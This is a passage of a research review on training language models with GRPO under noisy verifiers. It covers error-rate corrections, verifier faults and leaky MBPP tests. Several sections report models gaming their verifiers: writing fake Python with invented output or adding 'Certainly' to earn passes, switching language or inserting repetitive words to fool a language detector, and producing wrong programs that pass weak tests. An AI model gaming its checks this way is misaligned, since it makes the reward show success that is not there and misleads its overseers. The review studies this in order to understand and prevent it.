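The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, since a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss left the model almost unable to solve these problems.

Of the two verifiers with J = 0.3, the one with only false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite. The equation's behaviour early in training fits the result better. At the start, 87% of answers were wrong, which makes J/σ 1.6 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.7 for the one with only false positives. The first verifier passes few answers, all of them correct, while the second passes most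 wrong answers.

The models still differed in accuracy when the experiment stopped, so it cannot show whether noisy training would eventually catch up. Rad and colleagues draw no conclusion about the accuracy the models would eventually reach.

### Correcting GRPO for known error rates

Cai and colleagues adapted two corrections for random errors to GRPO. The backward correction replaces each reward with (r̃ − ρ₊)/J, the same unbiased estimate that Wang and colleagues used for control tasks and games. Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3, the corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.17 for a rejected one. If two of eight answers pass, the group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.72, so the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the correction.

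Cai and colleagues therefore replace the group's standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing scale. By default, they also subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group. This subtraction removes ρ₊ with or without the correction, so the correction then only divides every advantage by J. Egashira and colleagues describe this as effectively a change in the learning rate. The correction can still help when training includes a penalty for departing from the original model, because it restores the balance between penalty and reward.

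The forward correction multiplies the update for each answer by a weight, which is ρ₋ if the answer passes and ρ₋ − 1 if it fails. With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8, and they average

- for a right answer, 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0
- for a wrong answer, 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J

On average, then, right answers contribute nothing to the update, and wrong ones become less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, right answers become more likely, and the average update points in the same direction as it would with correct rewards. The method needs only ρ₋ and avoids dividing by a small J, which would amplify noise.

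Each weight is the verdict minus the constant 1 − ρ₋, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. An uncorrected learner would therefore move in the same direction on average, which weakens the theoretical case for expecting an improvement. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the average direction is the same, but note that the constant still affects real training, where batches are finite and GRPO limits the size of each change.

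To estimate ρ₋ during training, they send a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second verifier. Suppose the main checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400. If TinyV reviews 40 of the rejected answers and overturns 6, about 60 of the 400 rejections were wrong, and the estimate of ρ₋ is 60/660, or about 9%. This assumes that the main checker accepts no wrong answers and that TinyV's judgments are correct.

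The table gives the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on six maths problem sets. "Appeals" means that TinyV's decisions replace the checker's rejections without further correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Model judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
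| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction improved results with the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But appeals alone did worse than the checker for three of the four models, even though they should have repaired some of its false negatives. The benefit may therefore come as much from the different form of the update as from the error rate.

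The model judge did worse than the rule-based checker every time, and training with it made the Llama model worse than before.

Cai and colleagues also simulated errors that depend on how an answer is formatted. The verifier wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, the false positive rate was 20% in every format, and checking the same answer again always gave the same result. Training without correction lowered the smallest Qwen model's score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2 and the forward correction to 31.9. The corrections can therefore tolerate some departure from random errors at fixed rates, but Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested them against a false positive that the model can learn to trigger.

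### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors in a task where a program can always determine the correct answer. The models added and subtracted three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers started with a correct verifier and gave it one fault at a time. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four answers per problem.

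The table shows the percentage of new problems that two models solved at the first attempt after training.

| Verifier's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
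| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With random errors or the systematic false negatives, accuracy rose more slowly but usually ended close to its normal level. With 50% random false negatives, however, OLMo had not caught up after 500 steps.

A model can learn to get past a verifier that systematically rejects some right answers. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost no right answers passed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

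Systematic false positives made accuracy plateau when the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the correct one. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed. All answers in a group then usually received the same reward, which gave GRPO almost no learning signal.

When the trigger was "python", Qwen solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. This was also far fewer than it solved before training. It had learned to write text that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. When the trigger was "Certainly", it mostly added the word to otherwise normal working, so it could still solve many problems.

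The pattern was the same across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but it depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that fault had no effect on it.

### Why J does not predict the outcome

J averages over all wrong answers, so it can be high even when GRPO reinforces some of them. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are right, 4 are wrong but contain the trigger, and 76 are wrong without it. The false positive rate is 4/80, so J is 0.95. GRPO gives an advantage of 1.78 to each of the 24 answers that pass and −0.56 to each of the others. Wrong answers have an average advantage of −0.44, as the formula predicts, but the four with the trigger get as much reinforcement as the right ones. This violates the assumption that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing.

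J falls towards 0 as the trigger spreads, but it can't become negative, because this verifier never rejects a right answer. According to the rule for random errors, accuracy could stall but not collapse.

Accuracy can collapse because training can only make certain methods more likely, and the method that earns the most reward may rarely be right. Suppose careful arithmetic gives the right answer 60% of the time, while an answer with invented code is right 1% of the time but always passes. Careful arithmetic then earns an average reward of 0.6 and invented code earns 1, so GRPO reinforces invented code and accuracy falls towards 1%. Careful arithmetic with "Certainly" added also always passes and earns 1, but its accuracy stays at 60%.

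Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They calculate each answer's advantage using correct verdicts and average it over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these answers are better than average. They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers before training | Right answers after training |
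|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that accompany good working led to plateaus, while those that accompany bad working caused collapse if they were common at the start but did little harm if they were rare. With "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions over and over, but with "let me verify", it learned the arithmetic and stopped using the phrase.

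The equations in *Rate or Fate?* suggest one reason frequency matters. Among several kinds of right answer, the one most common at the start eventually displaces the others. The same should hold among any kinds of answer that the verifier always accepts, right or wrong.

A verifier with a lower error rate can even do more harm. The verifier that passed answers close to the truth allowed both overestimates and underestimates. When Egashira and colleagues removed half of this range, so that it allowed only one of the two, it made fewer false positives at first. But the models did worse, especially OLMo, perhaps because the errors now pushed them in one direction.

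The damage also depends on how reliably a trigger works. When "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. Models can eventually earn more reward by doing the arithmetic than by using a trigger that works half the time. Other triggers are hard for models to produce. When the verifier passed any answer within a certain range of lengths, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed.

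Using a correct verifier at every tenth step largely replaced plateaus with delays in learning, but preventing collapse required using one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger while also learning to solve the problem.

### False positives in a real test suite

Egashira and colleagues designed the faults they studied, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults that already existed in the original MBPP tests. A wrong program that passes these tests once will pass them every time.

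Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using five random seeds and 400 steps. One version of the training used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task, with everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, including a margin of 1.5 percentage points within which the original tests would count as no worse.

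On tasks outside the training set, the model trained with the larger test suite scored 0.20 points higher. The 95% upper limit on this gap was 0.75 points, well within the margin. The original tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but this had no measurable effect on ability.

Many of the false positives were real errors, not just harmless disagreements between test suites. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward on the original tests but failed the larger suite, and found that 48% were definitely wrong. In two other model families, the shares were 45% and 63%.

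But training did not amplify these errors. Their share of answers stayed about the same from the first steps onwards in two of the three families and declined in the third. It did not grow in a registered extension to twice as many steps either. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so Zhang suggests that GRPO was selecting existing mistakes, not teaching the models to exploit the tests. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different.

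The trigger for the "python" fault worked on every problem, so each success made the next one more likely. By contrast, a wrong program that passes the weak tests for one task usually doesn't help with others.

Because the errors are tied to particular tasks, a designer can find them before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Task rankings by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with rankings by false positives during training.

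The result covers short tasks, models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training runs of a few hundred steps. A more capable model could find shortcuts that work across many tasks, and longer training would give it more chances to learn them.

### How far the findings fit together

Gupta and Joshi's survey, published in October 2026, covers 58 studies, including all four of the main experiments above. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once the studies are sorted by whether the model could find and reproduce the verifier's errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that a model can trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or do little harm.

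This explains why some researchers found noisy rewards nearly harmless while others found them destructive. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is 0, the model learned nothing. Zhu and Kang instead replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong answers. The score fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. The forward correction didn't help, even with the true error rates.

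The survey also explains some losses from purely random errors. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, but they trained for a fixed time and penalised departures from the original model. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts lower final accuracy under those conditions too.

Other results remain unexplained. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A Qwen model specialised in maths improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when its rewards were completely random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. The theory predicts no improvement from random rewards, because J is 0.

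Researchers disagree about what caused the gains. GRPO limits how much each update can change the model, and these limits may amplify habits the model already has. The model may instead have seen the test problems before. Stronger models may also improve under such rewards for reasons unrelated to these limits. The gains largely vanished on newer problems, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. This difference between model families matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

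The survey's main distinction is also easier to apply after training than before. Conditional advantage and frequency can indicate whether a trigger is dangerous, but only if the designer already knows the trigger. Chance also affects the outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model was trained on maths problems with a language model as its judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seeds.
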